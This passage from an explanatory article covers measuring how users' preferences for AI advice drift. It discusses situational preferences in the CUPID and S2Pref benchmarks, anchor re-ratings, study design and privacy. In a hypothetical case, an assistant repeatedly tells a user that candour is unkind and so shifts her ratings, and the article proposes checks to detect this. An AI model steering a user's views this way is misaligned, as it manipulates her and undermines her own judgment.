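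A developer who does know the situation c can replace each score r(A) in the Bradley–Terry formula with r(A, c), a separate score for that situation. This assumes that a person's preferences are steady within a situation, and that the developer or the model can tell which situations are alike. Telling which situations are alike is difficult. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 756 simulated histories, each containing eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. Some histories include such a contrast, and in others the user's preference reverses within the same situation.

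None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, did well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Of the details it inferred about the user's preference, 49% were correct, and it found 65% of the details it should have found. When the researchers gave it only the relevant conversations, these figures rose to 70% and 85%. Much of the problem was therefore identifying which conversations were relevant. Among 50 poor answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, 86% relied on a preference from the wrong situation.

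In CUPID, most models did better when the preference had reversed, apparently because they relied on the latest conversations. That strategy works well there because every reversal is a real change of preference. The simulated users never get tired or misread a question, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model would recognise a false change.

*Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced S2Pref, a dataset of about 10,000 entries that separates stable preferences from situational ones. Its three tasks test whether a model prioritizes clues about the situation, asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and infers preferences efficiently. A preference is "stable" here if it does not depend on the situation. It could still disappear within a month, so a developer also needs to know when the person expressed it.

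### When ratings of blunt advice fall from 5 to 3

Suppose the woman who cares for her father uses an assistant that gives blunt advice, which she rates from 1 to 5 each week. Her ratings fall steadily from 5 in the first week to 3 in the tenth. The plain average is 4, and a latent state-trait model with a fixed lasting part would give about the same. If each rating loses 30% of its weight every week, the average is about 3.5. Which figure better estimates her lasting preference depends on why her ratings fell.

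| Possible reason | What happened | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real change of view | She found that tactful advice helped her more | Follow the recent ratings |
| Fatigue | She taps the middle of the scale to dismiss the question | Keep the early ratings and ask less often |
| Shifted scale | She now keeps 5 for exceptional advice | Correct for the shift and leave her preference alone |
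| Influence from the AI | The assistant kept telling her that candour is unkind | Check what she thinks once she knows this |

Fixed anchor items are the easiest check to run. The assistant stores a few replies from week one and asks her to rate them again in week ten. The table shows ratings she might give.

| Stored reply | Week 1 | Week 10: real change | Week 10: fatigue | Week 10: shifted scale | Week 10: AI influence |
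|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt advice | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tactful advice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct bus times | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| An obviously wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The stored replies also rule out two simpler explanations, that the assistant's advice got worse or that she began asking about different things. But we can't use them to tell a real change of view from the AI's influence. She might also remember her earlier ratings, so rotating several similar replies would be safer.

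The anchors should be close to the subject. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, people repeatedly rated features of images as well as their own feelings and personality. Of ten correlations between how much the image ratings varied and how much the self-ratings varied, only one was significant. How someone rates unrelated material may reveal little about how she rates advice, so her ratings of the bus times might not show a shift in what she means by good advice. Where people answer several questions at each prompt, *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes* (Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues, 2020) describes a statistical method for detecting when the answers begin to relate differently to what they are meant to measure.

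The developer can measure the effect of the questions themselves by asking a randomly chosen group of users less often. Suppose average ratings fall by 1.5 points among users who answer every day, but by only 0.5 among those who answer in just the first and last weeks. In that case, the frequent questions caused about one point of the fall, through fatigue or a shifted scale. This is an average, so the woman's own ratings may have fallen for another reason. Both groups use the same assistant, so the developer would need a group with a different version to detect the assistant's influence.

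A delayed re-rating shows whether the change lasts after a break. If the assistant asks her nothing for a month and she then rates the stored blunt reply 5 again, fatigue is the most likely explanation. If she still rates it 3, a change of view or a shifted scale is more likely. To test for the AI's influence, she would also have to stop using the assistant or switch to a neutral version. A return to 5 would then suggest that the assistant had influenced her. A lasting 3 would not rule out its influence, since the effects of a persuasive chatbot can persist for weeks.

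Finally, the developer can ask whether she endorses the change. The assistant would show her both ratings, tell her about anything it had said against candour, and ask which rating it should follow. She might say that she still wants blunt advice but had become harder to impress, which would suggest that her scale had shifted. Her explanation isn't enough on its own, because people sometimes defend answers they never gave. If the anchors show a specific change and she still endorses it after learning about the assistant's influence, the developer has good reason to follow her new preference, whatever started it.

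### More people, more prompts or longer gaps

These checks take money and patience that could go to ordinary questions. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 answers. The table compares three ways to use them, based on the variances for pleasant mood and assuming that nobody drops out and recruitment is free. The standard error is in units of the standard deviation of a single report.

| Plan | People | Prompts per person | Standard error of the population average | Reliability for one person |
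|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 1,000 | 10 in one burst | 0.026 | 0.68 |
| More prompts | 200 | 50 in one burst | 0.058 | 0.70 |
| Longer gaps | 200 | 10 in each of five bursts | 0.051 | 0.91 |

Sampling more people helps most when training a model that serves everyone, while a personal assistant benefits much more from longer gaps between prompts to the same person. Sending five times as many prompts in one burst barely improves the estimate of a person's lasting preferences, though it helps show how her preferences vary between situations.

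Longer gaps between bursts also lead more people to drop out. Keller and colleagues questioned Swiss school students for ten school days in each of three years, with 149 taking part in the first year, 122 in the second and 106 in the third. The Austrian study in *Short-term Frailty Index Fluctuations in Older Adults* kept a larger share of its participants, with 378 of 426 returning after a year, but its interviewers contacted people individually. Five bursts three months apart also take a year, and the company will probably have changed the assistant in that time.

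Making answers more accurate can help more than collecting additional ones. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, if shorter sessions cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, a developer would need only 56% as many comparisons for the same guaranteed accuracy. This is a reason to ask fewer questions, but a latent state-trait model needs several at each prompt. Keller and colleagues asked only one question about each emotion to make their study less intrusive, so researchers cannot separate the occasion's effect on an answer from error. A compromise would be to ask the extra questions at a random fifth of prompts.

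### Privacy

The information that best explains a change in someone's answers is often the most private. To compare bursts a year apart, a company must be able to link both sets of answers to the same person. It may also need to know that her father is ill or that she distrusts a colleague in order to model situations. Kim and colleagues recommend that companies anonymise such data, let users control what they store, or keep and process it on the user's own device.

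Processing on the device may be practical even with a small model. The smallest model tested in CUPID, Mistral 7B, scored 13 points higher when it worked from summaries of past conversations instead of the full text. Summaries also expose less data if stolen, although they may still contain the most sensitive facts.

A company could go further and delete old answers. With γ = 0.95, an answer 60 steps old has less than 5% of its original weight, so a time-weighted model would lose little. But if the company later found that the woman had been tapping the middle of the scale for weeks, it would no longer have the early ratings needed to correct its estimate. Her phone could store a few anchor ratings from each burst, which she could read and delete. This would preserve much of that evidence without a full record of what she had asked.
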